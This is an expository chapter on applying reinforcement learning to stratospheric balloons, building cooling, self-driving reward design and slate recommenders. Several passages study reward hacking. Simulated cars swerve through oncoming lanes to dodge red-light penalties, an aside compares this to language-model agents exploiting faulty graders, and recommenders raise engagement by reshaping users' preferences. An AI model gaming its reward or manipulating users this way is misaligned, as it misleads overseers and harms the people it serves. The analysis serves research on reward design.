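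The larger test was over the equatorial Pacific, where StationSeeker was known to work very well. A later version of the learned controller, Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours. It kept them within 50 km of the target more of the time than StationSeeker did and used less power. Candido, who was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped to build StationSeeker, does not say how large either difference was. StationSeeker tended to steer balloons quickly towards the target, overshoot and turn back, whereas Perciatelli44 moved them less and mainly kept them within the 50 km range.

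The trial's location may have helped the controller. In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary on the *Nature* paper, Osprey points out that station-keeping needs winds that blow in different directions at heights the balloon can reach. The equatorial stratosphere offers such winds for months at a time, and disturbances from higher latitudes probably added to them during the trial. Osprey therefore suspects that the controller might do less well elsewhere. Loon later used it in normal operations at several locations, and Candido reports improvements on almost every measure, but the controlled comparison covers only one region and one season.

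Loon closed in 2021. X, the Alphabet laboratory where it began, says the path to commercial viability was longer and riskier than hoped, so the closure is weak evidence of how well the controller worked. X's *The Loon Collection* preserves data from nearly 2,100 flights, the last in May 2021. According to the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *About RL HAB*, the company Aerostar has also steered balloons with deep reinforcement learning.

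### Why the balloon fits, and whether it needed learning

Unlike an opponent in StarCraft, which adapts to the agent's strategy, the wind does not react to the balloon. The balloon's position determines whether the agent is succeeding, and the agent can wait minutes before deciding. The theory of delayed actions, which mattered for the Atari robot, hardly matters here because the network needs only about a millisecond to choose an action.

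Loon's staff nevertheless engineered much of the fit. They supplied the simulator, the forecasts, the estimate of forecast errors, the reward, the safety layer and the episodes. A simulated flight can restart at any time, but nobody could reset a real balloon, one of which stayed up for 312 days.

Even when the agent-environment model fits a problem well, reinforcement learning may not be the best way to solve it. The abstract of the *Nature* paper argues that forecast errors, sparse measurements and the need for quick decisions rule out conventional control techniques. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests this claim in the public simulator with a planner that learns no policy. The planner has equations for the balloon and receives the same corrected winds as Perciatelli44. It simulates the next 12 hours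 and adjusts the planned actions to bring the balloon closer to the station without draining the battery. It carries out the first 72 minutes of the plan, then plans again.

Over 10,000 simulated flights, the planner kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Perciatelli44. It also averaged 9 violations of the battery limit per flight, compared with 22. The planner needed about 0.13 seconds of computation per step, over 100 times as much as the network, but a balloon can easily wait that long. (The percentages are low partly because the simulator includes places and dates with few useful winds, so they can't be compared with results over the Pacific.)

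Perciatelli44 did better than the planner when forecast errors were more than about three times their usual size. The planner treats its wind estimate as exact, and Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that the network may benefit from a cap on the wind speeds in its input. The comparison was done entirely in simulation, and the planner's equations matched the simulator's, though even a planner with much cruder equations beat Perciatelli44. The argument that conventional control cannot do this task now looks weak.

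### Nine difficulties of real systems

*Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2021) lists nine difficulties that hold reinforcement learning back outside simulations. The Loon project faced only some of them in full.

| Difficulty | The Loon balloon |
|---|---|
| Little data from the real system | Avoided with tens of millions of simulated flight hours |
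| Delays in sensing, acting or rewards | Small compared with a three-minute step |
| Many state and action dimensions | Many wind values, but only three actions |
| Constraints on safe operation | Separate safety layer |
| Partial observability and changing conditions | Estimated forecast errors, varied winds in training |
| Several goals at once | Distance and power combined in one reward |
| Quick decisions | Easy at this pace |
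| Learning from old logs alone | Unnecessary, given the simulator |
| Policies that operators can understand | Engineers studied the flight paths afterwards |

The simulator removed two of the nine challenges, and the slow pace removed two more. A system that lacks a good simulator or must respond within milliseconds would not have these advantages.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added most of the difficulties to four simulated tasks and measured how much performance dropped. In one task, the agent swings a pole upright on a moving cart. In the others, it makes a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a humanoid walk. They trained two strong algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, without adding remedies for the difficulties.

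Delaying actions or observations by up to 20 steps lowered the scores of both algorithms. Delaying rewards did less damage. On most tasks the drop became large only at around 100 steps, though it came sooner for the humanoid. Irrelevant extra inputs made little difference, but faulty sensors had a larger effect. At low fault rates, a sensor that stuck at its last reading did less harm than one that dropped out and sent a default value, even though the agent loses the same information in both cases.

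Constraints exposed a limit of the formal model. An ordinary MDP has one reward to maximise and no separate place for a rule such as "keep the cart on this part of the track". A constrained MDP adds one. It asks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest return $R(\pi)$ for which

$$C_k(\pi) \leq V_k \quad \text{for every constraint } k$$

where $C_k$ is the accumulated cost of violating constraint $k$ and $V_k$ is the permitted amount. The researchers tried the simpler route of mixing the two aims into one reward, $(1-\alpha)\,r_b + \alpha\,r_c$, where $r_b$ is the reward for the task and $r_c$ is the number of constraints satisfied. A larger $\alpha$ quickly reduced violations, but too large a value ruined performance on the task. Loon's charge for power is a mixture of this kind, and the engineers kept a separate safety layer as well. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that an agent unaware of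 its constraints may come to rely on such a layer lazily.

Experiments on changing dynamics altered the bodies and surfaces, for example by changing the length of the pole. Policies trained under fixed conditions often failed completely. Agents could learn when conditions varied between training episodes, but wider variation slowed learning.

The easy version of the combined test delayed actions and observations by three steps each and rewards by ten, added slight noise and ten useless inputs, made sensors fail briefly 1% of the time, and varied the bodies a little. Each of these changes alone left performance close to the best possible. The table shows D4PG's average scores, where about 1,000 is the best.

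| Added difficulties | Pole on cart | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

An agent with memory or a list of its pending actions could avoid some of this loss. But given these results, it is risky to judge a real system by considering its difficulties one at a time.

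### Cooling two buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues faced most of the nine challenges at once. Three of the researchers had also worked on the list, so the trial is better read as an illustration of it than as an independent test. They worked with the equipment company Trane to control two chiller plants, which cool the water used to cool a building's air. One plant served a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

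Luo and colleagues describe the task as an MDP. Every five minutes, the agent receives 50 sensor readings and sets 12 controls, such as target temperatures and which machines run. The reward is the negative of the energy used. They call the readings a state, but acknowledge in a footnote that the readings may not have the Markov property.

There was no accurate simulator, and a month of operation produced only about 10,000 examples. The team also had less than a year of logs from the existing controller, which followed fixed rules. It nearly always made the same choices, so the logs gave little evidence about what other choices would do. Networks trained on the logs predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not depend on the actions, so they were useless for choosing one. The team wrote tests based on known relationships, such as the energy wasted by running too many chillers at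 low demand, and cut the inputs from 176 available readings to 50. It eventually trained only on data from the agent's own experiments, although the old logs were about ten times larger.

The building managers could recognize an unacceptable situation but had never had to write down every rule. The team and its partners arrived at 59 constraints on actions and 24 on future sensor readings. Some constraints conflicted, which left the agent with no permitted action until people found the conflict and relaxed a rule. The old controller also violated some of the written constraints.

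At each step, the agent considers up to 100,000 actions that satisfy the first set of constraints. A group of networks predicts the energy use $E$ and each constrained reading $c$ that would follow. The average prediction is $\mu$, and $\sigma$ measures how much the networks disagree. Apart from occasional exploration, the agent chooses

$$\arg\min_a\ \big(\mu_E^a + \alpha\,\sigma_E^a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_c^a + \alpha\,\sigma_c^a \leq u$$

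where $u$ is the limit for that reading. Disagreement counts against an action, so the agent avoids actions whose effects it cannot predict well. When it explores, the sign of $\sigma_E$ is reversed and uncertain actions become more attractive. The building's own control system can still alter an action or take over.

The plants changed during the trial. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually make a chiller less efficient, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drift, then jump when someone recalibrates them. Engineers also changed the software that carried out the agent's commands. The team retrained the networks every day, but a daily update can't immediately correct for a sudden change.

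To measure savings under these conditions, the researchers alternated daily between the agent and the old controller for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex, and it kept to the comfort limits about as well as the old controller. The trial is good evidence for the system as a whole, but it was too short to test the parts separately, so nobody knows how much each of the many repairs contributed.

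One repair changed the decision problem. Chillers may not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so a decision about how many to run has long consequences. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to make that decision. The learned part had a horizon of only 15 minutes, or three steps, so the rules now handled most of the sequential planning that distinguishes an MDP from a contextual bandit.

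*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trial as two field experiments, not as a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning without public evidence that the controller was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to the one in those data centres, and with a horizon of three steps there is little difference between reinforcement learning and predictive control.

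## Writing the reward for a self-driving car

The balloon's engineers could measure the time it spent in range, and the cooling plants' reward was based on the energy they used. A self-driving car has to balance progress, safety, traffic law, comfort and the interests of everyone nearby. No instrument measures the total, so someone has to decide what to count and how much weight to give each item.

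In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers made these decisions in 19 papers, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten of the papers in detail, writing to the researchers for missing information, and developed eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault in the reward, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

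| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards for driving style instead of outcomes | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Ranking of outcomes that people would reject | 7 of 9 |
| Too much tolerance of crashes | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes that the agent learns to use | One mild case |
| Missing items | Not counted |
| Items counted twice | Not counted |
| Reward tuned by trial and error | 8 of the 8 whose researchers described their process |
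| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 |

The second and third checks cover nine papers because a crash seems to be impossible in the tenth paper's task.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards give the car that crashes a higher total. One of the seven, which came with the widely used driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a crash that wrecks the car. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route gets about 501, compared with 0 for a parked car and 1,003 for a full trip. A crash ends the episode, so the agent has a reason to avoid crashing once it is on the road, but it has no reason to stay parked even when it is certain to crash.

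### How many crashes a reward accepts

The other two rewards put the three outcomes in the right order, so the third check asks how likely a crash has to be before staying parked becomes the better choice. Suppose that a safe trip returns 10, a crash returns −10 and staying parked returns 0. If $p$ is the probability of a crash, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$p(-10) + (1-p)\,10 = 0$$

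The solution is $p = 0.5$. An agent that maximises this reward will drive whenever fewer than half of its trips end in a crash. If trips are 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, crashing on half of trips means one crash every 1.5 km.

Under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving is still worthwhile with a crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. Under the other reward with the right order, driving is worthwhile even with a crash every 0.11 km. These figures are rough. The strictest reward comes from a task in which a car moves at walking pace through a crowd on a map 40 metres wide, and one of the nine papers is about a racing game. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some trip lengths and speeds, and they left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. But no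 reasonable choice of assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) gives the US average as one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. By the same calculation as before, if each 1 km trip returns 10, the crash penalty would have to be about 8.3 million for driving at this human crash rate to be as good as staying parked.

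Researchers have a practical reason to avoid severe crash penalties, because an untrained agent crashes constantly and such a penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

Even a simple component of the reward, such as progress, is hard to define. Suppose the reward is proportional to the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every component in money, so that they can be added without arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10,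 one death cancels out the value of 1.16 million trips.

### Paying for progress without paying for crashes

Reward shaping adds rewards for behaviour that tends to lead to the goal, because an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal may never reach it by chance. Reward functions in the 19 papers included penalties for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane and turning the steering wheel. Each of these penalties can discourage good driving. For example, a car sometimes needs to change lanes to get away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward.

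Shaping can also reverse the ranking of outcomes. If we add a bonus of 30 to the earlier example, spread evenly along the route, a crash halfway returns $-10 + 15 = 5$, which is better than staying parked.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that indicates how promising it is, and adds to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$

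$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking alone.

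In the example, let $\Phi$ be 30 times the fraction of the route completed, with no discounting. The car gains 15 on the way to the halfway point. If it crashes there, the potential drops from 15 to zero, which cancels the gain, and the return is −10 again. A safe trip still returns 10. Driving in circles earns nothing, because the car loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. A bonus for every approach to the goal, with no penalty for retreat, would reward such circles without limit.

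The theorem is about the best policy, and an agent that is still learning may end up with a different one. A good potential speeds up learning, while a misleading one can slow it down. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that this form of shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates. Sutton and Barto recommend giving an agent hints through those estimates instead of through the reward. OpenAI's Dota 2 rewards were a loose version of potential-based shaping.

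### Whether one number can express any goal

Better weights would fix many of these rewards, but they would not settle whether any single number could be enough. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one number that the agent receives.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, where an outcome is a probability distribution over histories of observations and actions. The goal has a suitable reward if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

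1. Completeness: for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The indifference test relies on this axiom.
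5. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same experience $t$ before two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which depends only on $t$.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. They already guarantee a number for every history, but the reward for a step may then depend on everything that came before it. The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov, which means that it depends only on the latest observation and action. The value $u$ of a history that starts with $t$ and continues with $h$ is then

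$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the usual return, except that the discount rate may vary from step to step.

A limit on the chance of a crash violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for constraints in general. Suppose the goal is to maximise income while keeping the chance of a crash at or below 1%. Fast driving earns 10 with a 2% chance of a crash, and slow driving earns 8 with a 0.5% chance. Only slow driving is allowed, so it is better. Now mix each option with a 50% chance of staying parked, which earns nothing and carries no risk of a crash. The fast mixture earns 5 on average with a 1% chance of a crash, and the slow mixture earns 4 with a 0.25% chance. Both are allowed, so the fast mixture is now better, a reversal that independence rules out.

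A penalty for each crash can only approximate this goal. The best permitted policy drives fast a third of the time and slowly the rest, which earns 8.67 with a crash risk of exactly 1%, the limit. A penalty of about 133 per crash makes fast and slow driving equally good, so this policy is optimal, but so is driving fast all the time, which has twice the permitted risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that if two actions are both optimal in a state, so is every mixture of them, and therefore no Markov reward can make one particular mixture the only best policy.

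Completeness can also fail. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) mentions the philosophical view that some values, such as happiness and justice, cannot be compared, but a reward function has to rank them.

### Tasks without a Markov reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from tasks instead of axioms. One task is to pick a direction on a grid and always move that way. There are four acceptable policies, one each for north, south, east and west, and the state is the agent's position. Suppose some reward makes all four optimal. Then north and east are both optimal moves in every square, so an agent that zigzags between them is also optimal. So no Markov reward can make the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

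They also give an efficient algorithm that takes a small, fully known environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks in random environments with a few states had no suitable reward, so the grid is not an isolated case. A task can even have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who does not know exactly where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

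If the goal is to follow one known policy, a reward for it always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward of +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But to write that reward for a self-driving car, the designer must already have a policy for driving it.

These limits explain little of what Knox and colleagues found. Preferring a safe trip to staying parked, and staying parked to a crash, violates none of the five axioms, and a reward with a large enough penalty for crashing expresses that preference. The rewards in the seven papers could have ranked these outcomes in the right order, but they did not.

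### Ways around the limits

Including the agent's last move in the state solves the grid problem, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for repeating that move and −1 for changing direction. Adding information to the state also works for some goals that involve risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. If the goal penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the agent should choose the number it did not receive the first time, which it can do only if the state records that first number. Each addition multiplies the number of states, as pending actions did for the Atari robot.

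The designer can also state a limit on crashes as a constraint, as in the constrained MDP that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues use. This expresses the goal directly, but the designer must give up the claim that a single reward can express the whole goal.

Another option is to keep several rewards separate and choose the weights after training. A taxi company could then adjust the weight on fuel when fuel prices change, without training a new policy. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and the indifference test applies to that choice too.

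A program can also learn the reward from recordings of human drivers, or from people's judgements about which of two drives was better. Nobody then has to set the weights by hand, and a neural network can replace the list of items. But Knox and colleagues point out that people use learned rewards because they don't know the right reward, so they can't check the learned one against it. They suggest running their checks on learned rewards as well.

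### Self-play with a different reward for every driver

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used a hand-written reward and no human data to train a driving policy that did very well. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map and controls them all with copies of one neural network. A training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on eight graphics processors.

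The reward combines reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying centred in the lane, with penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh acceleration. Each simulated driver $i$ gets its own random weights $c_i$:

$$r_i = \sum_k c_{i,k}\, f_k(s, a), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid o_i, c_i)$$

Here $f_k$ measures one item, such as a collision, and $o_i$ is what the driver observes. The network receives the driver's own weights, so a single policy learns to drive cautiously under some weights and aggressively under others. The network doesn't receive the other drivers' weights or destinations, so it has to cope with drivers who may run a red light. The researchers can choose the weights after training, much as in the approach that keeps several rewards separate.

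The policy beat the best earlier programs on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In a long simulation with every driver's weights set for safety, the cars covered more than 3 million km between incidents. Humans average 829,000 km per crash, but the two figures are not comparable because all the simulated drivers were copies of the same policy, and they received positions and speeds directly instead of working them out from camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about real roads will have to wait for tests there.

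In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) built a similar system on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu and published the ranges of their reward weights. A car receives 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches, with up to eight waypoints in an episode. A collision at $v$ metres per second subtracts $C(1 + 0.1v)$ from its reward, where $C$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

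Even the most cautious setting, $C = 1$, fails the indifference test. At 10 metres per second, the penalty for a collision is 2, which equals the reward for eight waypoints. A car that crashes after four waypoints gets $1 - 2 = -1$, compared with 2 for a full run and 0 for staying parked. Suppose a fraction $p$ of runs crash this way. Ignoring the smaller terms, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when $p(-1) + (1-p)\,2 = 0$, which gives $p = 2/3$. Driving therefore has the higher expected reward as long as fewer than two thirds of the runs crash.

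Yet the trained cars are far safer than that. In 63 tests, two cars would have collided at a junction if neither had slowed down, and none did. A skilled driver can usually avoid a crash with very little loss of progress, so even a modest penalty is enough. Cars left the road equally rarely whatever their penalty for it, as long as its weight was above about 0.25. Very low weights still had an effect. About 19% of random pairs of cars include one with $C$ below 0.1, but such pairs accounted for 49% of collisions.

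The indifference test therefore shows what an agent would accept if safety and progress conflicted, but it does not predict how often a skilled agent will crash. Safety and progress do conflict when a car has to decide whether to set out in a storm, but these simulations do not test that decision.

### Rules that the reward left out

The networks trained by Sisask and colleagues scored about 30 out of 100 on a standard set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and trained on less experience, so this is not a clean replication. But some of the failures come directly from the reward.

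In their simulator, CARLA, a red light is represented by a line across the lanes that enter a junction, and the car is penalised for crossing it. The cars sometimes avoided the penalty by swerving around the line through the oncoming lane, much as language-model agents exploit faulty graders. These swerves accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others happened because CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

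The reward had no term for giving way. At junctions where one road had priority, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road in 59% of tests. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one of the 63 tests, so the cars had learned to avoid each other without learning which should go first. A term for giving way is difficult to write, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general method for computing whether a car gave way. One obstacle is that the answer can depend on what the other car would otherwise have done.

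More self-play may not supply such rules. Driving, unlike Go, is not zero-sum, and many conventions work equally well if everyone follows them. Cars trained only with copies of themselves can settle on a convention that no human driver expects. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They also count nine separately tuned items in the reward that Gigaflow's designers call minimalistic.

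Self-play may also matter less than Gigaflow's results suggest. *CaRL* (2025) used simple rewards and no self-play, and scored 93.1 on a benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93.8. It used a thousandth of the data but similar computing power. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage in training up to eleven copies of a car together over training one car among simulated traffic.

Cornelisse and colleagues get the conventions from people instead. Their reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise, which is the earlier example divided by ten. They first train a policy $\tau$ to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then train the main policy $\pi$ by self-play to minimise

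$$L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_o\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The second measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the imitator's in the situations the policy meets, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. AlphaStar's training included a similar penalty.

In nine-second tests among recorded human drivers, adding human data to self-play reduced the share of scenes in which the agent caused a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. A program that learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6%. But the human data also made the agent leave the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. The recorded drivers follow their original paths whatever the agent does, so the test shows whether the agent fits in with human driving, but not how people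 would respond to it.

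## Recommending to people whose tastes change

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees next. In reinforcement learning terms, the recommender is the agent and the user is its environment. An action is a slate, the list of items on the screen, and the reward is a click, a purchase or time spent watching. The agent observes whatever the platform has recorded about the user. Users respond to what they see, unlike the recorded drivers in the self-driving tests, and what they see can change what they want to see next.

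Most deployed recommenders have ignored changes in users' tastes. They predict how a user will respond right now and show the items with the best predictions, which amounts to a discount rate of $\gamma = 0$. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to plan further ahead on YouTube.

### Splitting a slate into items

Suppose the platform has narrowed its catalogue to 1,000 candidates and shows ten of them in order. The number of possible slates is

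$$1000 \times 999 \times \dots \times 991 \approx 9.6 \times 10^{29}$$

If a billion people each saw a thousand slates a day, it would take about $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ years to try each slate once. Even ignoring the order of items within a slate, there are $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ slates. A plain list of actions is therefore useless, as it was in StarCraft II.

The method that Ie and colleagues developed, SlateQ, learns a value for each item instead of each slate. It needs two assumptions:

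1. The user picks at most one item from a slate. If the user comes back for a second, that counts as a new step.
2. The reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked, and not on the rest of the slate.

Let $\bar Q(s,i)$ be the expected return once a user in state $s$ has clicked item $i$. The value of a slate $A$ is then an average over what the user might click:

$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s, A)\,\bar Q(s,i), \qquad P(i \mid s,A) = \frac{v(s,i)}{\sum_{j \in A} v(s,j)}$$

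Here $v(s,i)$ is the immediate appeal of item $i$, and every slate includes the option of clicking nothing. Platforms already have models that predict clicks, and these can supply $v$.

For example, let clicking nothing have an appeal of 1 and a value of 0, and consider a slate with room for two of these three videos:

| Video | Appeal | Long-term value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 9 |
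| B | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The slate of A and B is worth $(9+10)/5 = 3.8$, while the slate of B and C is worth $(10+6)/3 \approx 5.3$. Video A attracts clicks that would otherwise go to B. An exact method finds the best slate in a reasonable time. A quicker method takes the items with the largest products, which here gives the worse slate, A and B.

To learn $\bar Q$, the program waits until a user who clicked $i$ and produced reward $r$ returns in state $s'$ and sees a new slate $A'$. It then moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it observed:

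$$\bar Q(s,i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(s,i) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{j \in A'} P(j \mid s', A')\,\bar Q(s',j)\Big]$$

The second assumption is more doubtful. It implies that a user who scrolls past ten alarming headlines without clicking ends up in the same state as one who scrolls past ten pictures of cats. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that items a user doesn't click can still affect that user, but they treat the assumption as a reasonable simplification.

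In their simulations, a recommender that considered only immediate engagement got 4.5% more total engagement than random slates, and the best version of SlateQ got 9.7% more. On a problem with only 1,140 possible slates, learning a separate value for each slate gained 2.2% over random slates, while a simple version of SlateQ gained 6.3% and trained in about a sixth of the time. SlateQ still beat the short-term recommender when the simulated users read down the list and stopped at something they liked, which violates the assumed formula for $P$.

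The live test on YouTube ran for three weeks on a small share of users. Ie and colleagues kept the production system's network design and inputs but had it estimate long-term engagement instead of immediate engagement. They discounted rewards by the time between visits, since a user may return after an hour or a week. Engagement was consistently higher than with the existing system, even though the test used the quicker way of building slates and made only one step of improvement to the existing policy. The test did not measure whether users were happier or whether their tastes changed.

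### What the platform cannot see

A platform records clicks and viewing times, but not whether a person who watched until 3 a.m. enjoyed it or just couldn't sleep. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), a simulator of recommender systems, therefore includes hidden variables such as satisfaction and frustration. The user is a partially observed environment, and the recommender has to infer the hidden part from behaviour.

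SlateQ's network has no memory, so it relies on a summary of the user's history. Ie and colleagues argue that the summaries in a mature recommender contain almost everything needed to predict how a user will respond. That is plausible for clicks, because engineers have spent years testing which inputs improve click prediction, but less plausible for satisfaction, which those tests do not measure.

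Strictly speaking, every user is also a separate environment with different rules. Hardly any user produces enough data to learn from alone, so the platform pools everyone's data and relies on the state description to capture how people differ. For an advertising system at Meta, Xu, Bhandari and colleagues also assume that users do not affect one another (*Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). This makes the problem much smaller, but it leaves out friends who share posts. Mladenov and colleagues note that content creators respond to the recommender too.

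The platform's records are also incomplete because the previous policy decided what people saw. Suppose a system estimates that a user has a 1% chance of liking an opera clip, so it includes one in every thousand recommendations. If the true chance is 30%, the log of those thousand recommendations still has a 70% chance of showing no interest in opera. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, call such feedback self-censoring. The old logs from the cooling plants had the same problem.

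Loon's engineers could test a policy in simulated winds, but Xu and colleagues had no simulator of their users. They stayed close to the existing advertising auction and shifted it towards items with higher estimated long-term value. In a six-week live test, the change increased the number of users who went on to buy, subscribe or do whatever else the advertiser wanted.

### Changing the user to earn more reward

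Better records would help with all of this, but a deeper mismatch with the standard model would remain. The reward is the user's reaction, which depends on tastes that past recommendations help to shape. A recommender can therefore raise its reward either by finding what a person likes or by making the person easier to please. In Ie and colleagues' simulator, watching a video usually strengthens the user's existing attitude to its topic, so a recommender that plans ahead can gain by steering users towards topics with better videos. Ie and colleagues present this as an ordinary trade-off between the short and the long term.

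Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how easy such steering could be. They represent a user's tastes and an item's features as arrows of length 1, $p$ and $q$. The user's rating of the item is $p^\top q$, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, tastes move towards an item the user likes and away from one the user dislikes:

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q$$

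Suppose the user barely likes an item, with a rating of 0.1, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5. If the system recommends that item ten times in a row, the rating rises to about 0.99. A recommender can get nearly the highest possible ratings without learning much about the user, just by repeating any item that the user doesn't dislike. The model leaves out the fact that real people get bored. Dean and Morgenstern propose trying to keep tastes close to where they started instead, and they give an algorithm that roughly achieves this if the available content is varied enough.

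Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict these shifts before a platform deploys a new recommender:

1. Train a network on past slates and choices to estimate what each user will prefer next. Preferences are not in the data, so the method assumes a formula that links them to choices.
2. Let the new recommender pick a slate, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat.
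3. Score the chosen items by the user's preferences at the time, by the preferences the user started with, and by those the user would have developed under random recommendations. The last set stands in for how tastes would change without a recommender.
4. To discourage large shifts, train the recommender on the sum of the three scores instead of the first alone.

They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can check the estimates against a real person's true preferences. Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle, and users drifted towards preferences that they expected the recommendations to satisfy. Users chose more predictably in some parts of the circle, which made them easier to engage there. The table gives average total scores for the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

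| Preferences used for scoring | Short-term recommender | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, trained on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

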